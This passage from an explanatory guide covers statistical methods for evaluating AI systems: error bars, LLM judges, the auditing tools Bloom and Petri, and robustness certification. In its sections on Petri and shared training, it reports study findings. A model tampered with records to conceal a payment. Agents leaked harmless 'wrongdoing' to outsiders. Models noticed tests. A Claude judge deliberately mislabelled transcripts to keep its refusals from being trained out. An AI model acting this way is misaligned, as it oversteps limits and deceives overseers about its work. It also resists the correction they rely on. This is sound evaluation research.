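The formula assumes that the questions are independent. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, points out that many benchmarks break this assumption by asking several questions about one passage or translating one question into several languages. Suppose the bank's 400 questions consist of 40 customer scenarios with 10 questions each. If the assistant misunderstands a scenario, it may get most of that group wrong. With groups of size m and a correlation of ρ between scores in the same group, the standard error becomes:

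SE(clustered) = SE × √(1 + (m − 1)ρ) = 2 × √(1 + 9 × 0.3) ≈ 3.8 points

The interval now runs from about 72% to 88%, and the 400 questions give only as much information as about 108 independent ones. Miller gives a more general formula that estimates the effect from the scores and allows groups of different sizes. When Miller applied it to Anthropic's models, the standard error rose by 10% on one reading benchmark, RACE-H, but tripled on another, DROP, which has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages.

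*EU-Agent-Bench* (2025), which closely resembles the bank's example, tests whether AI agents act illegally under EU law. It uses 600 requests derived from 60 originals and adjusts the standard error to account for the 60 groups. Such adjustments seem uncommon. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small.

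#### Repeated runs

A language model can answer the same question differently each time. According to *evalci* (2026), two runs of one model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. Miller separates this variation from the variation between questions:

variance of the score = (variance between questions + average variance between runs) / n

Asking each question K times and averaging the results divides the second term by K. In Miller's example, where the chance of a right answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, two runs reduce the total variance by a third and four runs by half. No number of runs can reduce it by more than two thirds, so after a few runs the bank would do better to write new questions.

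The bank could make the answers steadier by lowering the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses its words. Miller advises against this unless customers will use the same setting. A model that picks the right option 60% of the time at its normal temperature would pick it every time at zero, so the test would overstate how reliably the model answers customers.

The right error bar also depends on what the bank wants to know. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published in February 2026, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalised accuracy, which is performance on all questions of the same kind. Customers can ask questions beyond the bank's 400, so the bank needs the interval for generalised accuracy, which is wider because it includes uncertainty from the choice of questions as well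 as variation between runs. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy.

NIST also analysed 22 language models on three benchmarks with a statistical technique that estimates each question's difficulty and each model's ability. The technique often gave narrower intervals, though it relies on more assumptions about the data. It also revealed differences hidden by averages. One group of models scored about 83% on both a set of word problems about tables and a set of logic problems, but answered individual logic problems less consistently. Repeating runs would therefore be more useful for the logic problems, while adding questions would be more useful for the table problems.

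#### Small samples and zero failures

The usual interval can be inaccurate with 100 questions or fewer, according to earlier work reviewed in *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025). If the assistant answers all 20 questions in a test correctly, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies that the assistant will never make a mistake. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) compares alternatives for small tests and finds that two established methods, the Wilson and Jeffreys intervals, perform best on simulated pass/fail data. The Wilson interval for 20 right answers out of 20 runs from about 84% to 100%.

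For rare failures, the bank can use the 3/n rule from its safety criterion. If the assistant completes 3,000 independent trials without disclosing a customer's file, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.1% at 95% confidence, or about 1,000 disclosures in a million uses. A single failure in the 3,000 trials would raise the upper limit to about 0.16%.

Even 0.1% may be too optimistic. If the 3,000 trials are 300 scenarios in ten wordings each, and the wordings of each scenario always pass or fail together, the bank has only 300 independent trials and the limit is about 1%. The limit also depends on the oracle, here the people checking the conversations. If they miss half of all disclosures, the limit for 3,000 independent trials doubles to 0.2%.

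### Comparing systems on the same questions

Suppose a vendor offers a new version of the assistant. On the same 400 questions, the new version gets 320 right and the old one 304, a difference of 4 percentage points. If the bank treats the scores as two separate samples, the standard error of the difference is √(2.0² + 2.1²) ≈ 2.9 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from −1.7 to 9.7 points, so the two versions could be equally good.

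Much of that uncertainty comes from the possibility that the questions were unusually easy or hard, which would affect both versions. A paired comparison removes it by looking at the difference on each question:

| | Old version right | Old version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| New version right | 292 | 28 |
| New version wrong | 12 | 68 |

The two versions differ on only 40 questions. The paired standard error is:

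SE(paired) = √(((28 + 12)/400 − 0.04²) / 400) ≈ 0.016, or 1.6 points

The interval now runs from 0.9 to 7.1 points, so the bank has reasonable evidence that the new version is better. Miller calls this gain in precision "free" because it requires no extra questions. Its size depends on how much the two systems' errors fall on the same questions. The bank can make this comparison only if it has the result for every question, which is a good reason to ask the vendor for those results as well as the average score.

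The more systems a bank compares, the more likely it is to find a difference where none exists. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models answering the same 400 questions. Testing all six pairs at the usual 5% level produced at least one false difference in 19% of the simulations. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, reduced this to 4%.

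Mandujano Reyes then compared six real models on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark covering 14 subjects. The models were small, and their scores ranged only from 23.8% to 29.1%. Five of the 15 pairs of models differed significantly before correction for multiple comparisons, and three did afterwards. Matching the models' answers question by question reduced the standard error of a difference from about 1.6 to 1.3 points, but did not change the number of significant pairs before correction. One of the three differences still significant after correction would not have been under another reasonable method, which gave a p-value of 0.0034 against a limit of 0.0033. A published ranking of models this close together is a poor basis for a bank's choice between them.

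### Contamination, saturation and repeated tuning

Error bars do not account for contamination, the presence of test items in a model's training data. Suppose an assistant would get 70% of new questions right but has memorised the answers to 40 of the 400 test questions. Its expected score is 0.1 × 100% + 0.9 × 70% = 73%. A bigger test with the same share of memorised questions would give a narrower interval around the same inflated score.

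Contamination also affects the loan screener. If someone applied twice, one application could be in the training data and the other in the test. The bank should put all of a person's applications on the same side of the split.

One way to detect contamination is to write new questions of the same kind and see whether the score drops, as Bean and colleagues reported it did for GSM8K. Small drops are hard to detect this way. The bank would need about 1,800 old and 1,800 new questions for a drop from 73% to 70% to be statistically significant, and the new questions would have to be as difficult as the old ones.

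Official guidance now covers these problems. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft of voluntary guidance in January 2026 on choosing benchmarks, running tests and reporting results. In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, published *Best Practice* (2026), which builds on the draft. It advises outside evaluators to inspect test items by hand where possible, calculate how many items they need, and keep questions or answers private to reduce contamination. It leaves the difficulties specific to testing agents to other guidance, so the bank would need more than this document to test an assistant that can move money.

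NIST has started an evaluation programme that withholds test data from developers, as PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reported. It will initially focus on large models that process both images and text. Keeping test questions secret prevents outside researchers from checking them for mistakes. Secrecy can also be hard to maintain, because an evaluator who tests a model on a vendor's servers has to send the vendor the questions.

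Saturation occurs when the best systems score so highly that a benchmark no longer separates them. Suppose one assistant gets 392 of 400 questions right and another gets 396. Even if the second got every question right that the first did, this would be weak evidence that it is better. If two equally good systems differed on four questions, all four would favor the same system one time in eight (p = 0.125). Errors in the reference answers also make high scores harder to interpret. If 3% of the answers are wrong, a system that is always right scores 97%, and a higher score could be a sign of contamination. Evaluators can add harder questions, but the new scores are not comparable with the old ones.

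Repeated tuning can inflate scores even if no test item enters the training data. Each time engineers adjust the assistant's instructions and keep the version with the best score, they may be choosing a version that was only lucky, as the bank did when it picked the best of 200 equally good screeners. Seca recommends setting aside unseen data for one final test. The bank could tune the assistant on 400 questions and withhold another 400 until the engineers have finished. If the assistant fails the final test and the engineers change it in response, the bank needs new questions for the next final test.

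## Using AI models as evaluators

If a person needs three minutes to check one of the assistant's conversations, checking 10,000 would take 500 hours. Evaluators therefore hand much of this work to AI models, which now score outputs, write test cases and run investigations of other systems. The bank could have one model mark the assistant's replies, another invent customers who try to get into someone else's account, and a third play those customers through long conversations. Models also monitor systems after release. The evaluating models make mistakes in all of these jobs, and the bank has to measure those mistakes before it relies on the results.

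### How a model judge works

A model judge is an AI model that scores another system's outputs. The evaluator writes a rubric (scoring instructions) and sends it to the judge with a transcript (the record of a conversation and any actions the system took). The judge returns a score or label, often with a short explanation. Under one rubric item for the assistant, for example, the judge might label a transcript "bad" if the assistant reveals account details before the customer passes the identity check. A program then counts the labels.

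An AI judge does not always return a usable label. In *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), a test of systems that look up documents before answering, the judge returned an empty label for 5% of 6,920 responses, and the researchers counted these as "false". Such a rule can change a result by several percentage points, so researchers should report it.

A judge can also compare two outputs and pick the better one. This works well for choosing between two versions of the assistant, but it doesn't show whether either is good enough.

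### Agreement with human raters

AI judges do best when the rubric contains the expected answer. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, the judge only had to compare each response with a summary of the expected unsafe answer. Across 100 examples, it agreed with one human annotator 95% of the time and with the other 96% of the time. The kappas were 0.90 and 0.92, close to the 0.94 between the two annotators.

AI judges agree less with people when they have to decide for themselves what is harmful, but people also agree less with each other on such questions. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.71 between its judge and human raters, compared with 0.76 among the humans. In *Chain of Risk* (2026), two judges labelled final responses as safe or unsafe and agreed with people slightly more (0.74) than people agreed with each other (0.68). Both checks were small, with 30 responses in the first and 80 in the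 second.

An AI judge can agree well with humans on average but poorly on a particular criterion. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), a study of replies to users with symptoms of psychosis, found a kappa of 0.74 between the majority vote of three judges and the human consensus, but the kappa for single criteria ranged from 0.34 to 0.97.

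AI judges may also be too lenient. Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, deleted the second half of the user's last message in medical conversations, so that a safe reply had to recognise that something was missing. On a sample of 50 replies, four AI judges approved between 66% and 84%. One independent clinician approved 52% and another 70%, so the judges' apparent leniency depends partly on which clinician they are compared with. The study is small, and its author was a third rater.

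Matters of taste are even harder to judge. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 picked the same outcome as human voters in 68% of chatbot comparisons. None of these figures measures how well a judge would mark the bank's own customers' conversations. To find out, the bank's staff need to label some of those conversations and compare their labels with the judge's on each criterion.

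### Position, length and the judge's own outputs

Some judge errors are systematic, such as letting the order of the answers affect the verdict. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had judges from four model families compare pairs of answers to 194 prompts, showing each pair in both orders. Swapping the order changed the verdict in 55.4% of cases, and in 78.8% for the Gemma judge. Coin flips would reverse the verdict half the time, so these judges were responding to position. Evaluators usually run both orders and count a reversal as a tie, but here that would discard more than half of the comparisons. All four model families date from 2024, and newer judges may be more consistent.

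The length of an answer affects AI judges in different ways. Of the five judges in *Judging the Judges* (2026), most favoured longer answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 favoured concise ones. When the longer answer was more complete, each judge chose it at least 88% of the time. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), which tested judges of answers about images and text, found that padding an answer distorted verdicts more than changing the order did. A detailed rubric seems to help, since *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found no advantage for long answers when judges marked against one.

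A judge's bias towards its own answers is harder to establish, because a strong model's answers may deserve the high scores it gives them. *Play Favorites* (2025) adjusted for quality and still found that GPT judges and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers too high. Two weaker Claude models showed almost no such bias, and Llama 3 8B scored its own too low.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, offer a less worrying explanation for much of the effect. A model that gets a question wrong will often fail to recognise a wrong answer when judging, whichever model wrote it. The researchers compared a judge's votes for its own wrong answers with its votes for other models' wrong answers to the same questions. For example, if a judge picks its own wrong answer 40% of the time and another model's 36% of the time, only the 4-point difference counts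 as self-preference. When they reproduced four earlier studies this way, the judge's uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and half of the results lost statistical significance. For one Gemma model, self-preference fell from 43.5% to 22.9% but remained significant.

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that self-preference persisted even with objective criteria, but was much worse when judges compared two answers directly.

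### Correcting for judge error

If the bank knows how often its judge is wrong, it can correct the total without knowing which labels are wrong. Let θ be the true share of bad transcripts and p the share that the judge flags. The judge catches a share q₁ of the bad transcripts (its sensitivity) and clears a share q₀ of the good ones (its specificity). The flags are a mixture of real catches and false alarms:

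p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 and that Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply to model judges:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Suppose the judge catches 90% of bad transcripts, clears 95% of good ones and flags 7% of all transcripts. The true rate of bad transcripts is (0.07 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1), or about 2.4%. Out of 10,000 transcripts, about 235 are bad, and the judge catches 212 of them. It also flags 488 good ones, so roughly seven in ten flags are false alarms.

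The result is very sensitive to specificity. If the judge cleared only 93% of good transcripts, false alarms alone would account for the entire 7%, and the corrected rate would be zero. The bank has to estimate both error rates from transcripts that people have labelled, which adds uncertainty:

SE(θ) = √( p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ²q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁ ) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

In this formula, n is the number of transcripts the judge scored, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of good and bad transcripts that people labelled. With 10,000 judged transcripts, 200 labelled good ones and 100 labelled bad ones, the standard error is 1.8 points and the 95% confidence interval runs from zero to about 6%. With 2,000 labelled good ones, the interval would run from about 1.1% to 3.6%. Labelling more bad ones would hardly narrow it. Lee and colleagues derive a rule for dividing the labelling work, which in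 this example implies about nine good transcripts for every bad one.

The correction also assumes that the judge's error rates stay the same. Suppose the bank gets a new version of the assistant that produces bad transcripts just as often as the old one, but writes in a style that makes the judge clear only 93% of its good transcripts. The judge would flag about 9% of all transcripts. If the bank reused the old error rates, it would calculate a true rate of 4.7% and conclude that the new version produced bad transcripts twice as often.

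Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found in real data that a judge's error rates can differ between the models it evaluates. On biology questions, one judge's value of q₀ + q₁ − 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one, was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for another's. Using the same error rates for two models led to a confident but wrong conclusion about which was better. Fiedler recommends measuring the judge's error rates separately on each model before sharing them between models.

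Such a correction would not make the judge accurate enough to check the bank's limit of one disclosed file per 100,000 conversations. At that rate, a judge with a 5% false-alarm rate would wrongly flag about 5,000 conversations for each real disclosure. It could still save people from reading the other 95,000, as long as the bank allows for the disclosures that the judge misses.

### Combining a few human labels with many machine labels

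Prediction-powered inference uses a small human-labelled sample to correct a large machine-labelled one directly. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced it in 2023, and *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) lists a growing number of uses in AI evaluation. The basic estimate is:

estimate = judge's average on the large sample + average of (human − judge) on the small sample

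Suppose a judge model accepts 88% of 10,000 replies from the assistant. Staff mark a random sample of 400 similar replies and accept 328, or 82%, while the judge accepts 350 of the same 400, or 87.5%. The judge's acceptance rate is 5.5 percentage points too high on the sample, so the corrected estimate for the 10,000 replies is 88 − 5.5 = 82.5%.

Using the judge makes the estimate more precise. If the judge and the staff disagree on 38 of the 400 replies, the standard error is about 1.6 points, compared with 1.9 for the human labels alone. Without the judge, the bank would have needed roughly 610 human labels to reach the same precision. *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) reports a similar gain on one set of tasks, where its method narrowed the interval to 85% of its usual width.

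A poor judge can make the basic estimate less precise than human labels alone. A refinement called PPI++ deals with this by adding a weight, λ:

estimate = human average on the small sample + λ × (judge's average on the large sample − judge's average on the small sample)

With λ = 1 this is the basic estimate, and with λ = 0 it does not use the judge. The method chooses λ to minimise uncertainty, so it gives less weight to a judge whose outputs correlate poorly with the human labels. In Fiedler's simulations, PPI++ deteriorated less than the Rogan–Gladen formula as judges got worse.

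The small sample has to resemble the large one. If the bank reused 400 labels from last year, when the assistant made more mistakes, the human–judge difference could be out of date. Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan–Gladen formula stays unbiased even then, if the judge's two error rates have not changed. A fresh random sample avoids the problem and is the safer choice for the bank.

An AI judge is sometimes not worth using. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare anonymous chatbots. After correction, none gave a more precise answer than using the same number of human labels directly. On AlpacaEval, another set of comparisons, GPT-4.1-mini did give a more precise answer.

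### Generating test cases with Bloom

Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, describe an open-source tool that turns a description of a behaviour into a test. The bank might ask it to measure how often the assistant gives in to a caller who claims to be a customer's relative. Bloom works in four stages:

1. A model reads the description and any example transcripts, and writes out what would count as the behaviour.
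2. It invents scenarios, each with a simulated user, instructions for the tested model and a setting.
3. A model plays the user and supplies the results of any tools, while the tested model responds.
4. A judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10, and another model summarises the results.

Bloom's main result is the share of conversations that score at least 7. Nobody knows the true rate of most such behaviours, so the researchers instructed models to show ten unusual habits and checked whether Bloom could tell these models from ordinary ones. It could for every habit except self-promotion, which the ordinary model turned out to show just as often. On 40 transcripts that the researchers labelled by hand, Claude Opus 4.1's scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with theirs. This figure is probably somewhat too high, because they had refined the judge's instructions by studying the Claude models'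 mistakes.

The choice of model for the earlier stages can change the result. When GPT-5 conducted the conversations, the gap between a model with one planted habit and an ordinary model was 1 point, compared with about 6 when other models conducted them. When different models wrote questions to test political bias, GPT-5's were mostly neutral and Grok 4's leaned more towards the Democrats. If two vendors each offered the bank a Bloom score, it could compare the scores only if both vendors had used the same configuration.

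### Investigations with Petri

Bloom measures a behaviour the researcher has already chosen, while Petri searches more widely. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released Petri in October 2025. A researcher using it starts with a seed instruction, a short plain-language description of something to investigate. For the bank's assistant, the instruction could be "Pose as a manager under time pressure and try to get a transfer approved without the second signature."

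In Petri, an auditor model plans the investigation and talks to the target, the model under test. The auditor writes the target's instructions, plays the users, invents tools and makes up their results, so the target's actions, such as payments, have no real effects. It can also roll the conversation back and try another approach. A judge model then scores the transcript on several dimensions, such as deception and sycophancy (flattery and undue agreement). Petri runs many investigations in parallel and ranks the transcripts, and researchers read the most worrying ones.

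In the first study, Anthropic ran 111 seeds on 14 models. Average scores for "misaligned behavior" ranged from about 0.15 to 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored best, slightly ahead of GPT-5, but Anthropic developed both the tool and the top-ranked model. The company also noted that the model's tendency to speculate about being in a test complicated the comparison. The scores depend on which seeds the researchers include, so they don't measure the probability of bad behaviour in real use.

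Researchers learned more from reading the transcripts than from the averages. Some models working as agents in fictional companies tried to report wrongdoing to outsiders, even when the supposed wrongdoing was harmless, such as putting sugar in candy. These attempts fell sharply when researchers removed the instructions that gave the models freedom to act.

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), from Anthropic and elsewhere, later used Petri for a larger investigation, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*. They wrote scenarios, ran them, read the transcripts themselves, and repeated the revealing scenarios 20 times per model. In one, a company founder asks an agent to remove a suspicious $35,000 payment to himself from the records. GPT-5.5 tampered with the records in 13 of 20 runs. Like a red-teaming result, this does not estimate how common the problem is in practice.

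#### Making the tests more realistic

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in use. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (January 2026) added a classifier that checks each of the auditor's actions and sends back any that look implausible for rewriting. The developers also rewrote seeds to include more background and less obvious temptations. Together, these changes cut the rate at which Claude models mentioned being in a test by a median of 47.3%. The classifier alone cut it by 37.2% and the new seeds alone by 21.7%. These figures would not include models that notice a test without mentioning it.

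As a side effect of the changes, some models took fewer unrequested actions, apparently because they overlooked temptations that now appeared later and among ordinary material. A lower score could therefore mean that the test had become weaker rather than that the model was safer.

Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, measured realism by showing a model one Petri transcript and one real one and asking which was real. At first, the model judged the Petri transcript to be the real one 4.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it could not tell them apart. Giving the auditor real instructions, tool definitions and code raised that rate to 32.8%. How often the tested models cheated on their tasks did not change significantly.

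Version 3 has an add-on called Dish. According to Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish*, it runs the target inside the same software, with the same instructions and tools, as in actual use. The bank could use Dish to test the assistant as customers use it, rather than the model alone. Version 3 also incorporates Bloom.

### Shared developers and shared mistakes

An assistant and a judge from the same developer may have learned from much of the same data and have the same blind spots. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) had eight judges rank answers to medical questions. Judges placed the two answers from their own model family 1.27 positions nearer the top than other judges did, although one of those two answers was the judge's own.

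Awuni and colleagues removed that complication by never letting a judge score its own output. Each family's answers still received 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from the judge in the same family than from the other judges. The judges were scoring the same answers, so answer quality cannot explain the difference. Familiarity might explain it, because the judges found each word fragment in their own family's answers about twice as predictable, and accounting for this reduced the effect by 61%. In Afrasyab's medical test, leaving out the judge from each model's own provider changed which model looked safest.

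Unlike some other studies, *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* found little sign that AI judges favour answers from their own model family. Judges from two families followed a detailed rubric, and each gave the two families' answers average scores within about 0.01 of each other. The evidence is limited because the study used only one model per family, but it suggests that the bank should write a precise rubric before worrying about which family the judge comes from.

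Evaluators can also combine judges from several developers. A majority vote across five model families reduced self-preference in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, and Anthropic used judges from three developers for Petri 2.0. But a panel provides less independent judgement than its size suggests. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.391 between the errors of nine judges. By the same reasoning as for questions in groups, the nine judges are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. The bank therefore needs human labels even when every judge agrees.

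Another reply is to separate the tool from the developers it evaluates. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* that Anthropic transferred Petri to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit evaluation organisation, in May 2026, with the release of version 3. Anthropic said this would help others see the results as neutral. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* describes the tool as a joint project with a team at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. No developer now controls the tests, but a Claude model used as the judge still has the same training.

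That training can also matter for reasons unrelated to recognising familiar text. Lynch and colleagues gave judges 18 transcripts in which a Claude model had refused an operator's instruction on ethical grounds, and asked whether the model had complied. The correct label was always "non-compliant". When told that transcripts with this label would be used to train such refusals out of future models, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of calls. It did so in 27.8% of calls when the prompt left out this statement, and in 16.7% when the prompt reversed the consequence. In their written reasoning, the judges sometimes cited the effect on training as the reason for their label.

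Judges from four other developers were wrong in 1.1% to 14.4% of calls with the original prompt. The researchers had picked transcripts about values that Claude models tend to defend, so this result doesn't show that the other judges are more reliable in general. Error rates measured with one prompt may not hold when another prompt tells the judge what its labels are for. A stricter definition of compliance reduced Mythos Preview's wrong labels to 6.7%, but 75.6% of its calls then returned no valid label, mostly because it declined to give one. If the bank's software counted missing labels as passes, those refusals would look like good results.

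## Measuring robustness

An AI system that screens loan applications can go wrong because applicants mistype their incomes, because some adjust their answers until they get a loan, or because a recession changes who applies. A system that handles one of these problems well may fail at another, so the bank has to measure robustness to chance errors, deliberate attacks and population changes separately.

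Suppose an application has 1,000 plausible variants, and one of them flips the decision. If customers make mistakes at random, the screener gets this application wrong about once in 1,000 times. An applicant who can try every variant gets the wrong decision every time. To measure robustness to chance errors, the bank can corrupt applications the way customers do and average the results, but for attacks it needs the worst case. Neither figure measures how the screener will perform in a region where the bank has never lent money. To test that, the bank needs applications from the region or similar ones.

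### Perturbation sets and robust accuracy

Worst-case measurement starts with the perturbation set S(x), the versions of case x that the system should treat alike. If every answer is either right or wrong, the earlier formula R(h) becomes robust accuracy:

robust accuracy = share of cases x for which h(x′) is right for every x′ in S(x)

One bad version is enough to fail a case.

The result depends heavily on which changes the set allows. Suppose the screener is right on 900 of 1,000 applications as submitted. It stays right on 850 if the stated income can change by up to 1%, on 760 if it can change by up to 5%, and on 610 if applicants can also reword their job titles. A vendor could truthfully advertise any of these figures. A larger set is not always a better test. Burden and colleagues define robustness by how far factors unrelated to the task affect a system's behaviour, but a 50% higher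 income is clearly related to creditworthiness, so ignoring it would make a screener worse rather than more robust.

Researchers who test image classifiers usually define S(x) by a distance. The ℓ∞ norm limits the change to any single pixel, while the ℓ2 norm limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A classifier may withstand the changes allowed under one limit but not those allowed under the other. According to Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter's *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), an attacker limited to an ℓ2 distance of 1 could change one pixel by 255 brightness levels, from black to white, or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each. Under an ℓ∞ limit of 8 levels, the attacker could change every pixel by 8 levels but could not turn a black pixel white.

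Robustness is harder to achieve when S(x) is larger. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) lists several networks trained to be provably robust on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories. One network, trained for an ℓ∞ limit of 2 levels, was right on 83.5% of unaltered pictures and provably right throughout S(x) on 66.0%. For a network of the same design trained for a limit of 8 levels, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%. Training for the larger limit thus lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures by 26.3 percentage points.

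### Bounds from attacks and proofs

Evaluators can seldom calculate robust accuracy exactly, but they can find upper and lower bounds for it. Suppose the bank attacks the screener on 1,000 applications and finds a wrong answer somewhere in S(x) for 350 of them, including those the screener gets wrong without any change. Robust accuracy on this sample is at most 65%, and a better attack could only lower that limit. If a verification program then proves that the screener is right throughout S(x) on 500 applications, robust accuracy is at least 50%. The other 150 remain unresolved. Developers will tend to overstate robustness if they report only attacks and understate it if they report only proofs.

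The gap can be too wide to show which of two networks is more robust. Ladner and colleagues describe two CIFAR-10 networks that differ only in width. A verifier had 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 images. For the narrower network, it certified 66.0% of the images and ran out of time on another 6.6%, so robust accuracy is between 66.0% and 72.6%. For the wider network, it certified 60.3% and ran out of time on 14.3%, so robust accuracy is between 60.3% and 74.6%. The narrower network has the higher certified score, but the wider one could still be more robust.

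### Attacks adapted to the defence

The standard way to search S(x) uses the model's gradient, which shows how the output would respond to a slight change in each input. The program takes a small step in the direction that most reduces the score of the right answer, returns to S(x) if the step went outside it, and repeats. Because the search can get stuck, testers restart it from many random points. For one set of competition problems, the designers ran 100 steps from each of 1,000 starting points to remove pictures for which they could find failures. Calculating the gradient requires white-box access, so testers without that access have to estimate it from many queries or search another way.

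Even a long search can miss a failure. The competition includes SoundnessBench, a benchmark with planted failures that gradient searches struggle to find.

A defence can also stall a particular search without removing any failures. Suppose the bank's screener rounds every income to the nearest $1,000. A tiny change in income usually doesn't affect the score, so the gradient for income is zero and the search stops. An applicant who knew about the rounding would change the income by more than $1,000. Many published defences for image classifiers have had weaknesses that their makers' tests missed. Cohen and colleagues recount that stronger attacks broke most of the many training methods that had seemed to work.

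Testers therefore need an adaptive evaluation, in which they know how the defence works and design the attack to get around it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) assumes, as is usual in computer security, that the attacker knows the design and has plenty of computing power. It does not count a defence as secure if breaking it takes a day on ordinary hardware. The paper points to the same pattern of failure in defences against poisoned training data and in methods for making a model forget what it has learned.

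### Certificates from randomised smoothing

A certificate is a mathematical guarantee that an output stays the same for every input in a defined set, so no later attack can disprove it. Cohen and colleagues obtain certificates by building a smoothed classifier, g, from the original classifier, f. To classify an input, g adds random noise to many copies of it, runs f on each copy and returns the most common answer. The noise added to each input value follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ.

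Suppose there are two classes and f gives the answer A on a share p of the noisy copies of x. The guarantee follows from working out how far an attacker would have to move x before A lost its majority:

1. Of all classifiers that give A with probability p around x, the one most vulnerable to a change δ has a flat boundary at right angles to δ.
2. That boundary must be at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p) from x. Here Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given point, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse.
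3. Moving x towards the boundary by the length of δ, written ‖δ‖, lowers the probability of A to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ).
4. This probability stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p).

The certified radius is therefore:

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

If σ is 0.5 and p is 0.99, R = 0.5 × 2.33 ≈ 1.16, and no change with an ℓ2 length below 1.16 can alter g's answer. With more than two classes, R is σ/2 times the difference between Φ⁻¹ of the top class's probability and Φ⁻¹ of the runner-up's. The proof assumes nothing about f, so it applies to a network of any size. Cohen and colleagues also prove that these probabilities alone cannot guarantee a larger radius.

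The evaluator has to estimate p by sampling. If 300 noisy copies all give the answer A, then by the 3/n rule p is at least 0.99 with 95% confidence. With 3,000 copies, the lower bound rises to 0.999 and the radius to about 1.55, so ten times as many samples increase the radius by only a third. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) identifies the time needed for predictions and certificates as the method's main weakness.

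The certificate applies to g, not to the original f, and it guarantees that the answer stays the same, even if that answer is wrong. It also covers only changes that are small in ℓ2 distance. A slightly rotated picture can be far outside the radius, and there is no obvious way to measure the distance between a job title and its rewording. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes how researchers have adapted smoothing to regions of other shapes, and cites several results pointing to an inherent trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Cohen and colleagues' results on ImageNet are consistent with such a trade-off. With the best noise level for a radius of 0.5, they certified 49% of pictures, and the smoothed classifier was right on 67% of unaltered ones. With the best noise level for a radius of 3, the figures were 12% and 44%.

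### Verifying a network

Verification programs try to prove, without changing the classifier, that no input in S(x) produces a forbidden output. This problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently. According to *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), the leading programs usually handle large networks by being sound but incomplete, meaning that they never certify something false but sometimes give no answer.

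Most programs that try to prove a network is robust use bound propagation, which calculates the range of values each unit can take. For example, a small network might have one input, x, between −1 and 1, two hidden units, a = max(0, x) and b = max(0, −x), and an output y = 1.5 − a − b. To prove that y is always positive, the program works out that a and b are each between 0 and 1, so y must be between −0.5 and 1.5. The proof fails even though y never falls below 0.5, because the calculation allows a and b to both be 1, which no input can produce.

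Branch-and-bound solves this by splitting the problem. If x is zero or more, b is 0 and y is between 0.5 and 1.5. If x is zero or less, a is 0 and y has the same range. Both halves are safe, so the network is safe for every x. A larger network may need many more splits, and each undecided unit can double the number of pieces.

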